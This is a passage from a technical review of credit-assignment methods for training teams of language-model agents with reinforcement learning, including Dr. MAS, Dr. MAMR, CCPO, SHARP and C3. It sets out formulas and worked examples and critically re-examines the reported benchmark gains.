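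This rewards an agent for helping the others improve, but its own current answer counts for more than any single later answer. Suppose an agent in a two-turn discussion can give a first answer that raises its own score by 0.3 but lowers everyone's average score on the second turn by 0.2. Its reward rises although the final answers get worse, so the reward isn't factored with respect to them. Park and colleagues' formulation allows separate weights for each agent and each turn. Park and colleagues trained models on maths problems and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They report that training the models together improved the discussions, that training them individually was not enough, and that the gain carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task.

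ReMA, by Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), has a planning role that breaks a problem down and monitors progress, and a solving role that does the calculations. The two take turns until the planning role marks the problem as finished. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, both roles use one set of weights with different prompts, the grader scores only the final answer, and every turn of a run receives the same group-relative advantage. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 models, training raised the two roles' average score on seven maths benchmarks from 30.6% to 42.6% with 3 billion parameters, from 50.2% to 52.0% with 7 billion and from 55.4% to 57.2% with 14 billion. A single model trained with GRPO scored higher at every size.

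### Noise from the other roles

One CORY ablation nearly isolates the effect of noise. Ma and colleagues kept the summed reward but stopped the observer from reading the pioneer's answer. The scores became unstable, and both copies of the model drifted further from the original. Ma and colleagues compare this to adding noise to the reward.

The baseline rule explains why it matters whether one copy reads the other's answer. If neither can, the partner's score carries no information about a copy's own answer, and a baseline can predict that score only from the question's difficulty. With two answers that are each right half the time, adding the partner's score doubles the variance of the reward from 0.25 to 0.5. If the observer reads the pioneer's answer, PPO's value network can learn to partly predict the pioneer's score from the observer's context, and subtracting that prediction removes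 noise without changing the average update. The observer's score also becomes useful for training the pioneer, because it reflects whether the pioneer's answer helped the observer.

MAPoRL removes some of this noise by excluding from each agent's reward its teammates' scores from the same turn, which the agent could not have affected. This requires no extra scoring because the verifier already scores each answer separately. A team that receives only a single score for its final output can't split its reward this way.

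MAGRPO has a different source of noise in tasks with several turns. From the second turn on, each sample continues its own conversation, so the group mean mixes returns from different situations, as it does for an executor that gets a different plan in each run. *MAS-OPD* (2026) raises the same objection to using GRPO unchanged in teams such as a coder and a tester. The mismatch adds noise but no bias, because the other samples' returns don't depend on the message being scored. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

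### Updates of the wrong size

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which the number of messages each role writes varies between runs. In its search team, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information to answer a question. If more is needed, a search role writes a query for a search engine and the verifier checks again. When there is enough, an answer role writes the final answer. Ordinary GRPO gives every message in run i the advantage (R_i − μ)/σ, where R_i is the team reward for that run and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the team rewards in the group.

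Suppose four runs in a group of five succeed. Then the mean reward μ is 0.8 and the standard deviation σ is 0.4, so every message in a successful run has an advantage of +0.5 and every message in the failed run has −2. The answer role sends one message per run, and its five advantages average zero. The search role sends one message in one successful run, three in the failed run, and none in the others. Its advantages are +0.5, −2, −2 and −2, which average −1.375.

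By the baseline rule, shifting all of a role's advantages by a constant does nothing to its average update. Over many groups, lowering the probability of whatever the search role happened to write has no consistent direction. But each individual update becomes a large step in a partly random direction. Feng and colleagues give a formula for the size of these steps. If g_k is the gradient from one message by role k and z_k is that gradient before the advantage multiplies it, then

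E‖g_k‖² = E‖z_k‖² · [ σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)² ] / σ² + Δ_k.

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the team reward over role k's messages, so a run counts three times if the role speaks three times in it. Δ_k is a covariance between the size of z_k and the squared advantage, and Feng and colleagues argue that this covariance is usually small. In the example, the search role has a μ_k of 0.25 and a σ_k² of 0.1875, so its multiplier is (0.1875 + 0.3025)/0.16, or about 3.1. The answer role's multiplier is exactly 1.

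Their method, Dr. MAS, uses each role's own statistics:

A = (R_i − μ_k) / σ_k.

This makes the multiplier 1 for every role. The search role's message in the successful run now gets +1.73 and each of its messages in the failed run gets −0.58, so these values add up to zero.

The correction is usually described as being for roles with different reward distributions, but it applies to fewer teams than that might suggest. All roles in a run receive the same team reward, so their distributions differ only if the roles speak in different runs or a different number of times per run. If a planner and an executor each speak once in every run, μ_k equals μ, σ_k equals σ, and Dr. MAS is the same as GRPO.

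Feng and colleagues also prove that the gradient grows without limit if the multiplier does, but the multiplier is bounded when groups have a fixed size. In any group of N numbers, none lies more than √(N−1) standard deviations from the mean, so the multiplier is at most N − 1. The search experiments used groups of five, so the multiplier was at most 4 and the mismatch could at most double the typical size of a gradient. In one GRPO run, the search role's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became undefined. Most of that growth must have come from z_k, perhaps because many oversized updates had already damaged the model.

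The experiments covered the search team and a maths team in which a verifier accepts a solver's work or sends it back, for up to two rounds. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Task and model | Weights | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
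| Maths, Qwen3-8B | separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS scored higher than GRPO in all eight settings. Feng and colleagues' headline gains, 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on search, are relative to GRPO's scores. In percentage points they are 3.2 and 5.3. Three quarters of the search gain comes from the last row, where GRPO training broke down and the agents stopped calling the search role. Preventing that collapse is the clearest benefit of Dr. MAS. In the other three search settings the gain averages 1.8 points. The results give no spread across repeated training runs, so gains of this size could partly be luck.

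Feng and colleagues tested each half of the correction separately in the setting that collapsed. Using each role's own mean but the group's standard deviation raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%. Using the group's mean but each role's own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%, nearly as much as both halves together. The researchers suggest that the roles differ more in the spread of their advantages than in the average. Adding the correction to GSPO, another group-based algorithm, also raised the 3-billion-parameter models' average search score from 34.0% to 37.1%.

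None of this gives the signal more information about which role deserved the reward. Every message a role writes in a run still gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns among the problems Dr. MAS leaves open.

### A role that stops mattering

Zhang and colleagues found that one of ReMA's two roles often did almost nothing. In one example, the roles had to count the ways to arrange the letters of the word ELLIPSE. The planning role did the whole calculation but overlooked the second E, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The solving role returned an empty message and then repeated the wrong answer.

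To measure this laziness, Zhang and colleagues adapted a technique for finding which steps of a model's reasoning matter. They blocked the model's attention to all the tokens of one message, so that it couldn't read that message directly when producing the next one. They measured the message's influence as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. In the untrained team, both roles had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the solving role had much less influence than the planning role, and in one run that they tracked over time, the solving role's influence fell almost to zero.

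They also tried better prompts, which told the planning role not to calculate the final answer and the solving role never to return an empty message. This narrowed the gap, but the solving role still had less influence than before training. Accuracy on the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark was 75.0% without training, 74.4% with ReMA, and 75.6% with ReMA and the new prompts. ReMA alone therefore solved three fewer problems than the untrained system and six fewer than ReMA with the new prompts, so the evidence that the solving role lost influence is much stronger than the evidence that this loss made the answers worse.

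The measure is also limited because it tracks a message's effect on the next message, not on the team's success. A misleading message can have a lot of influence, and a solver that correctly confirms a finished calculation may have very little.

#### Why it happens

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training objective, which averages over a run's T turns to stop long runs from dominating. Each turn therefore has a weight of 1/T. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run begin in the same way and both succeed with an advantage of +0.5, each message has a weighted advantage of 0.25 in the short run and 0.125 in the long one. By their theorem, the short run produces the larger update at a given turn unless the long run's unweighted gradient is larger by at least a factor equal to the ratio of the two lengths. During the first 20 training steps, runs with empty or copied messages were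 shorter on average, so the successful ones received extra reinforcement.

However, the 1/T weight also magnifies failures, so the messages in a short failed run lose more probability than those in a long failed run. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the gains and losses cancel on average and the weighting favours neither.

The weighting can favour a shorter but worse continuation when several continuations are better than the team's average. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time, a two-turn continuation succeeds 80% of the time, and a four-turn continuation succeeds 90% of the time. Their average advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, are +0.2 and +0.3. After the weighting they become +0.10 and +0.075, so training pushes harder towards the two-turn continuation. Once the team's average passes 70%, the preference reverses, but only if the team still produces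 long runs to learn from. The weighting could therefore start a lazy habit early in training, but it doesn't fully explain why the habit lasts.

Park and colleagues' analysis of a simple game suggests another reason. Two agents choose on each turn whether to collaborate or work independently. Collaborating pays less at first (R_col, against R_ind for working independently), but enough collaboration unlocks a higher reward, R_syn, for both. In a two-turn version, an agent whose partner collaborates with probability π should collaborate only if

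(R_syn − R_ind) · π ≥ R_ind − R_col.

With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 for R_syn, R_ind and R_col, collaborating is worthwhile only if the partner collaborates at least 40% of the time. Below that, working alone is better, and a partner that reasons the same way has no reason to change either. In longer games, Park and colleagues found that an agent trained against a fixed partner tended to avoid collaboration, even when the partner collaborated 70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. Similarly, an agent in the planning role that has learned to expect empty replies does better by solving the whole problem itself, which leaves the agent in the solving role with nothing to add.

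#### Rewarding influence and restarts

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Dr. MAMR, drops the 1/T weight and adds two terms to the advantage of each message:

A = A_outcome + 0.1 · C + 0.1 · S.

C rewards influence, S rewards useful restarts, and the trainer normalises all three terms before adding them.

To calculate C, the trainer hides a message from the history and measures how much this changes the probability of the next message the model actually wrote. A single comparison depends heavily on wording, so the trainer averages over messages that express nearly the same idea, taken from the whole group of runs. It finds these messages by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The calculation requires extra passes of the model over existing text, but no new runs.

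Zhang and colleagues call C "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar messages, whereas a Shapley value averages over the orders in which members could join the team. C also doesn't include the team reward, so a role can earn the bonus by misleading the next one. Because C depends on the message it scores, it isn't a valid baseline, and adding it biases the gradient estimate. Its low weight limits these problems but doesn't remove the incentive to write messages that the next role will merely echo.

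The restart term addresses a side effect of more collaboration, which is that the solving role can get stuck on its own earlier mistakes as conversations get longer. Dr. MAMR lets this role write a restart marker, discard its previous messages and begin again from the planning role's instructions. The trainer then compares the probability of the final answer with and without those messages. Unlike C, the restart term depends on whether the team's answer is correct. The term is +1 if hiding the messages makes a correct answer more probable or a wrong answer less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases.

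Dr. MAMR averaged 48.1% on the seven maths benchmarks with the 3-billion-parameter model, 58.4% with the 7-billion and 62.5% with the 14-billion, which is 5.5, 6.5 and 5.3 points above ReMA. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the influence of both roles grew during training. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of that model, each without one component, and tested them on four of the benchmarks.

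| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR with the 1/T weight | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| Dr. MAMR without the influence term | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Dr. MAMR without the restart term | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |

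The influence term makes the largest difference on average, followed by the removal of the 1/T weight, but the first two benchmarks are small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the gap between 13.3% and 20.0% is two problems. Fine-tuning, rather than credit assignment, may also explain some of Dr. MAMR's advantage over ReMA. The original model rarely restarted by itself, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. They report no such preparation for the baselines.

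### Telling the faults apart

Unstable learning can cause a role to fade, as in Feng and colleagues' search team, which stopped calling a search role after unstable updates. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ReMA's training reward fell to zero after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 20. They attribute this to laziness, but a role faded and learning was unstable in the same runs, so it is hard to say which came first.

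The faults respond to different remedies. Noise shrinks when the trainer averages over more runs or subtracts a better baseline. Bad scaling shows up as spikes in one role's gradient norm, and changing the normalisation can correct it. Neither remedy helps when a role no longer affects the outcome. Fixing that requires other changes, such as to the prompts, the division of work, or the reward itself, as in Dr. MAMR.

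There may also be no need to change anything. If the planning role can solve the problems just as well alone, an idle solving role uses some computation but doesn't lower accuracy. Checking this requires comparing the team's success rate with and without the solving role, or with its messages replaced, because influence on the next message doesn't show whether the role improves accuracy.

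## What does removing an agent reveal about its contribution?

The gap between a team's results with and without a role can also be used to train that role, since this gap is a difference reward with an empty default. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method called CCPO in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. In their setup, a thinker writes some reasoning about a maths problem, and a solver reads it and writes the final answer.

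### Running the solver alone

For each problem, the trainer runs the whole team four times. It then has the solver answer the same problem four times without any message from the thinker, and pairs each team run with one of these solo answers. The thinker's raw credit for run j is

Δ(j) = R_joint(j) − R_solo(j).

With rewards of 0 and 1, the credit Δ is +1 if the team is right and the solver alone is wrong, −1 if the team is wrong and the solver alone is right, and 0 if the two results agree. The trainer standardises Δ with a running mean and standard deviation and squashes the result to between −1 and 1. It then turns the problem's four values into group-relative advantages, as in GRPO.

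The solver can't be removed in the same way, because nobody else writes a final answer. Scoring a missing answer as 0 would not help either, since the solver's difference reward would then just be the team reward. Li and colleagues give the solver a blend instead:

r_solver = g · z_joint + (1 − g) · z_solo.

Here z_joint and z_solo are the standardised scores of the team's answer and the solo answer. The weight g equals 1/(1 + exp(−μ_Δ/σ_Δ)), where μ_Δ and σ_Δ are the running mean and standard deviation of Δ, so the team's score counts for more when the thinker has been helpful. But g is 0.5 when the thinker adds nothing on average, and even a thinker that raised accuracy from 40% to 80% on every problem would bring it only to 0.65. A large part of the solver's signal therefore comes from the solo answer's score. The solver produces the two answers independently, so this score is noise when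 training on the team's answer. The solver learns to work alone from this score only if the trainer also applies the advantage to the solo answer.

### How much noise the solo run removes

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the thinker's average update unchanged. The solver writes the solo answer without seeing the thinker's message, so the score satisfies the baseline rule. They also show that the subtraction reduces variance if the solo score is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is.

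Shared reward under GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so a solo-score baseline should be compared with that rather than with no baseline. Suppose the team is right 60% of the time and the solver alone 40%. If the size of ∇log π is unrelated to the reward, the noise in the update is roughly proportional to the average squared signal. That is 0.60 for the raw reward, 0.52 after subtracting a single solo score, and 0.24 after subtracting the team's average. A single solo score is a poor baseline because it varies as much as the reward does.

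CCPO also subtracts a group mean at the end, so the solo runs add little useful information. The solver's chance of solving the problem alone is the same for all four of the thinker's messages, so it cancels, and the solo runs add only random variation from which solo answer each message is paired with. If all four team runs are right, shared reward gives each of the thinker's messages an advantage of 0. But if the solver alone is right twice and wrong twice, CCPO gives +1 to the two messages paired with wrong solo answers and −1 to the other two. These advantages cancel over many problems, but they make the updates noisier. A removal baseline makes more sense when the trainer can do only one team run per problem and so has no group mean to subtract.

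### Uneven results

Li and colleagues trained four models on 7,500 maths problems and compared CCPO with shared reward. The table gives percentage accuracy under GRPO, with shared reward before each arrow and CCPO after it.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | – | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | – | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
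| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 78.0 → 79.4 | 13.3 → 6.7 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Its gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, between 5 and 11 problems out of 500. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell by 12.5 points, or five problems, and the other models gained four to six problems. The MATH500 advantage disappeared in some runs with GSPO. Olmo 3 7B, for example, scored 84.4% with CCPO and 87.0% with shared reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences. They also note that they did not match compute. The solo answers raise the number of messages per problem from 8 to 12 and the number of answers to grade from 4 to 8.

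The CCPO paper tested whether the solver used the thinker's message by removing the thinker after training. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 53.4% to 52.0% with Llama, and from 77.6% to 76.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. The thinker therefore helped, but with the two larger models, the CCPO solver alone matched or slightly beat the full team trained on shared reward (52.0% against 51.8% with Llama, and 76.0% against 75.4% with Qwen2.5-7B). The improvement may therefore have come mostly from the solver's blended signal and extra practice rather than from better credit for the thinker. To separate these explanations, one would need to train the thinker with CCPO's credit and the solver with the plain team reward.

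### Masking workers in a search team

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), extends removal to a team with more roles. A planner splits a question into subtasks and calls a worker for each one. The worker searches the web or runs code and reports back. The planner and workers share one set of weights, and each receives a reward with three parts:

0.9 · team reward + 0.9 · marginal credit + 0.1 · tool score.

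The team reward is 1 if the planner's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the tool score measures how many of the agent's tool calls were valid. To calculate a worker's marginal credit, the trainer masks that worker's contribution, gets a new final answer, and subtracts the new answer's score from the original answer's score. In a successful run, a worker whose tool calls are all valid receives 1.9 if the team would have failed without it and 1.0 if the team would have succeeded anyway. In a failed run, the same worker receives 0.1 if the answer is still wrong after masking and −0.8 if masking makes it right. The trainer then normalises each agent's rewards over the eight runs on the same question.

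The planner's marginal credit is a constant times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0. A worker's credit can be positive only in a successful run, so this average is the share of workers without which the run would have failed. When two workers confirm the same fact, masking either one leaves the other's report in place, so both workers and the planner get a marginal credit of 0, even though the team needed one of the reports. A planner can therefore earn less credit by having two workers check a fact than by relying on one.

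The experiments used Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several connected facts. The model was tested on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three benchmarks not used in training. MATPO, the closest comparison, trains a planner and workers on the team reward without marginal credit.

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
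|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent trained with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports headline gains of 23.66% over the average score of single-agent methods and 14.05% over that of multi-agent methods. These gains are relative, and each average includes an untrained system. The gain over MATPO alone is 1.75 points, or 5.7%. On MuSiQue, marginal credit for the planner alone raised the score from 47.0 to 47.6, credit for the workers alone raised it to 48.0, and credit for both raised it to 50.76. The paper interprets the larger gain from combining them as the two kinds of credit reinforcing each other, but on 200 questions the difference between 48.0 and 50.76 is only five or six answers.

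Calculating marginal credit for every worker nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question, down from 9,100. It is unclear how much of the accuracy gain MATPO would have achieved with twice the training time. After SHARP training, more than four fifths of calls had a marginal credit of 0. Masking a worker turned a right answer wrong for 13.0% of calls and a wrong answer right for 4.4%.

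The credit can be hard to interpret. In one example, a question asked what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker found the figure of 92%. With the worker's report masked, the planner noted that a tool's response was missing and answered 85% from memory. The comparison therefore measures how the planner responds to a visible gap in the trace. A team that never had this worker might have planned differently from the start.

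The other question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet. With this report masked, the planner leaned towards the Democratic-Republicans. The example is presented as a case of a harmful worker, so the grader evidently counted that answer as correct, and no credit method can correct such a mistake in the team reward.

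Masking can also break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the message it judges. As SHARP describes it, the trainer masks a worker but preserves the other agents and their interactions. If the preserved text includes a subtask that the planner wrote after reading the masked worker's report, the baseline still depends on that report. To avoid this, the trainer must regenerate all later text from roles that the report could have influenced.

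### Removal compared with the Shapley value

SHARP's name refers to Shapley values, but its worker credit uses only the marginal contribution of an agent that joins last. To see the difference, suppose a planner alone scores 0 because it never writes a final answer, an executor alone scores 0.3, and the two together score 0.8.

| Joining order | Planner adds | Executor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, then executor | 0 | 0.8 |
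| Executor, then planner | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Removal from the full team | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's score of 0.8, but the removal credits add up to 1.3 because each role gets full credit for the part of the success that required both roles.

The Shapley value is plainly fairer for dividing a payment, but that advantage matters much less for training, because a role can learn the right behaviour whatever the roles' credits add up to. If the planner switches to a plan that raises the team's score from 0.8 to 0.9, its removal credit also rises by 0.1. Its Shapley value rises by only 0.05, plus half of any change in what the plan achieves without the executor. Because that last term depends on a team nobody intends to use, a Shapley credit with fixed defaults can favour the worse of two plans.

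Shapley values also require much more computation. With ten agents, each of the 1,024 partial teams needs several runs to estimate its average score, whereas removing one agent at a time needs only ten reduced teams. Even that takes considerable computation in a chain where each role reads everything before it. Removing each of the first nine roles in turn and rerunning the later ones takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 new messages, compared with 10 in the original run.

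Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a framework for using full Shapley values in teams of language models. They trained no models, describing their contribution as conceptual and leaving experiments for later work. In their design, the trainer finds the value of a partial team by replaying the recorded run up to the first turn of an absent agent. The agents that are present then write new messages, while the absent ones contribute nothing or the output of a frozen model. To save runs, the trainer can average over a random sample of joining orders. Twenty orders of ten agents involve at most about 200 partial teams.

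The framework then divides an agent's Shapley value φ among its k messages. A judge, which can be another language model, gives each message a rating s of +1, 0 or −1 for whether it fits the direction of the agent's overall contribution. The message receives

φ · [ 1/k + λ(s − s̄) ],

where s̄ is the agent's average rating and λ sets how much the ratings matter. If the executor in the example wrote two messages rated +1 and 0, with λ = 0.25, they would receive 0.34 and 0.21 of its 0.55. Yang and colleagues state that all the credits add up to the team's score. This is true only if a team made up entirely of defaults scores 0. With a frozen model as the default, the credits add up to the improvement over that model.

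For failed runs, where the total to divide is zero, the proposed framework would find the first message that put the team off course and train the agent that wrote it to prefer a corrected version. It would find this message by binary search, repeatedly judging whether the run was still on track at the midpoint of the messages left to search. But binary search assumes that a run stays off track once it has gone wrong, and the framework also aims to reward agents for repairing earlier errors. If a repair has put the run back on track by the midpoint, the search misses the original mistake and may settle on a later one.

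### The value of an agent and the value of its message

The main objection to removal is that deleting a plan from the executor's input only compares having that plan with having none. Training the planner requires comparing the plan with others it might have written.

Chen and colleagues make the objection precise. Let P_with be the distribution of contexts that a later role reads when the agent is present, and P_without the distribution when an empty message replaces the agent's own. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the later role reads the message word for word, then

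TV(P_with, P_without) ≥ 1 − π(empty message | h).

Agents hardly ever write an empty message, so the distance is close to 1. Now let V(o) be the average team reward once the later role has context o. Removal adds an offset to the agent's credit of

B = E_with(V) − E_without(V), with |B| ≤ (max V − min V) · TV.

These formulas don't depend on the number of runs, so more sampling gives a more precise estimate of B but does not make B smaller.

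The result proves that later roles read something different, but not that the reward changes. Even with a distance near 1, the bound allows the offset B to be anything from zero to the full range of V. If the executor ignores its plans, for example, V is the same for every context and B is zero. Li and colleagues' removals after training give some idea of the average offset in practice, between 1.4 and 4.6 percentage points on MATH500. Offsets on single problems could be much larger, because problems where the thinker helps and problems where it does harm partly cancel in the average.

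To see what the offset does, take the original planner–executor team, in which half of the plans are good, and suppose the executor succeeds 30% of the time with no plan.

| Plan | Team's success rate | Removal credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| bad | 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Both removal credits are higher than the advantages by 0.3, the difference between the average success rate with a plan (0.6) and the rate without one (0.3). As a result, a bad plan gets positive credit for being slightly better than no plan, even though the planner would usually do better by writing a different one.

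Chen and colleagues note that the offset is the same for every message at a decision point, so it does not change their ranking. Removal therefore gives a biased estimate of a message's advantage, but the average policy update is still correct if the trainer draws the reduced run independently of the message. Suppose one log-odds parameter controls the planner's choice, so that ∇log π is +0.5 for a good plan and −0.5 for a bad one. The removal credits then give an average update of 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.1, and the advantages also give 0.1. The offset does add noise unless a group mean cancels it, as in CCPO.

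The offset does matter when comparing credits across roles. If a checker at the end of the chain makes no difference on average, its typical message gets a removal credit of 0, while the planner's bad plan gets +0.1. Anyone using these credits to find the weak point in a failed run would blame the checker instead of the planner.

Removal is better suited to deciding whether an agent should take part. It can show that a thinker adds too little to justify running it, or that a planner keeps calling workers whose reports change nothing. Calling a worker is also one of the planner's actions, so a run without the call is a fair comparison for that choice, provided the trace the planner sees has no visible gap. To learn which plan to write, the planner needs a comparison with other plans for the same problem. C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, provides this by replacing the message and letting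 the later roles continue.

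## Can one message be replaced and the run continued?

Researchers first reran text from the middle in order to train a single model. PPO normally relies on a value network to predict how a half-finished solution will turn out. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced that network with reruns. The state of an unfinished solution is simply the text so far, so a trainer can feed that text back to the model and let it finish again. VinePPO does this nine times from each point between two reasoning steps and takes the share of correct answers as the value V of that point. The advantage of a step is then

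A = V(after the step) − V(before the step).

If three of nine reruns succeed from before a step and six of nine succeed from after it, the step's advantage is +0.33. The trainer uses the reruns only to measure the advantage and does not train the model on them.

The value networks that VinePPO replaced explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, but the one for a 7-billion-parameter model was poor at comparing possible next steps. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. VinePPO's iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's with this model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and about one third with the smaller.

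*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) trains a team in which each role writes one step: a generator writes a solution, a verifier criticises it and a refiner writes the final answer. For each training problem, the method samples three solutions, three critiques of each solution and three refinements after each critique, which gives 27 final answers from 39 messages. A refinement has a value of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. A critique's value is the average value of its three refinements, and a solution's value is the average value of its three critiques.

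MALT then labels a message good if its value exceeds 0.5 and bad otherwise. Each role first trains to imitate its own good messages. The verifier and the refiner also train on pairs of good and bad messages written in the same context, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the good message more probable relative to the bad one.

The cut-off discards information. If a bad plan succeeds 40% of the time and the trainer tries it three times, the trainer labels it good in 35% of cases. On a hard problem where the best plan succeeds 40% of the time and the worst never does, both are usually labelled bad, so the planner usually learns nothing from comparing them. MALT is also off-policy, meaning it trains on data from an older version of the models. The untrained model writes the whole tree, so a critique's value reflects how well an untrained refiner would use it.

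Motwani and colleagues report a relative improvement of 15.66% on MATH, from 49.50% to 57.25%, but they compare a single untrained model that answers once with a trained team that takes a majority vote over three runs. With the same voting, the untrained team scored 53.50%. Without voting, training barely changed the Llama 3.1 8B team's accuracy, which went from 51.75% to 52.25% on MATH and from 84.75% to 83.50% on the easier GSM8K benchmark. A smaller Qwen model did improve without voting, from 60.50% to 71.00% on GSM8K.

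### How C3 assigns credit

C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, also continues several messages from the same context, but it keeps the numerical values and measures them afresh with the current models in every round of training. The trainer freezes a copy of the current policy and runs the team, recording everything that each role reads. At a decision point it samples n messages from the role in that context. For each message it restores the trace up to that point, inserts the message, and lets the later roles finish the run. After c_j such continuations of message j, the average reward Q̂_j estimates the message's value. The advantage compares this with the results of the other messages:

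A_j = Q̂_j − b_j, where b_j = Σ c_k · Q̂_k / Σ c_k, summed over the messages k other than j.

With equal numbers of continuations, b_j is the leave-one-out baseline from RLOO.

For the two-role team, the trainer samples two plans and four answers to each. It uses the eight answers twice, as continuations of the plans and as alternatives for the executor. If three of the four answers to the first plan are right, but only one of the four answers to the second, the first plan has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the second has −0.5. Each right answer to the first plan is compared with the other three, two right and one wrong, so its advantage is 1 − 2/3 = +0.33. The wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. Unlike shared reward, C3 compares each answer only with other answers to the same plan.

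### When the estimate is unbiased

C3's estimate equals the true advantage on average if the later roles would act and succeed with the same probabilities whether the recorded trace or the complete system were restored. Chen and colleagues express this condition as "the trace is the state". The condition holds in their maths teams because each prompt contains only the problem, earlier messages and fixed templates.

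The average reward of message j's continuations is an unbiased estimate of its value, Q(h, a_j). The baseline comes from the other messages, which the same role produces in the same context, so on average it equals the value of the context, V(h). Because the baseline does not depend on message j, subtracting it leaves, on average, the advantage Q(h, a_j) − V(h). C3 therefore does not have the kind of offset that removing a message adds.

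The trainer must also fix the number of continuations in advance. Suppose it instead ran continuations from each message until one succeeded, then scored the message by the fraction that succeeded. A message that leads to success 40% of the time would score 1 if the first continuation succeeded, 0.5 if it took two, and so on. These scores average 0.61, well above the true 0.4.

A single comparison can be inaccurate even though the estimate is unbiased. In the running example, a good plan has an advantage of +0.2, but if the trainer samples two good plans, their advantages average zero. The good plan's estimated advantage averages +0.2 only over many draws of the other plan.

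### Noise and the number of roles

Given the sampled messages, the remaining noise comes from the continuations. If each of n messages gets c continuations, and σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message, the estimated advantage has a variance of

σ²/c + σ²/(c(n − 1)) = σ² · n / (c(n − 1)).

The first term is the noise in the message's own average, and the second is the noise in its baseline. In the running example, σ² is 0.16 after a good plan and 0.24 after a bad one, or 0.2 on average. With four plans and four answers to each, the noise has a variance of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.26, while the true advantages are only +0.2 and −0.2. An estimate from 16 answers can therefore easily have the wrong sign, so training has to average over many problems.

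Chen and colleagues checked the formula on six maths workflows, all using the released Qwen3-4B model without further training. The noise they observed was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. They emphasise that the formula has no term for the number of agents. But a longer chain can still change σ², as well as the size of the differences between messages, which the noise has to be compared with.

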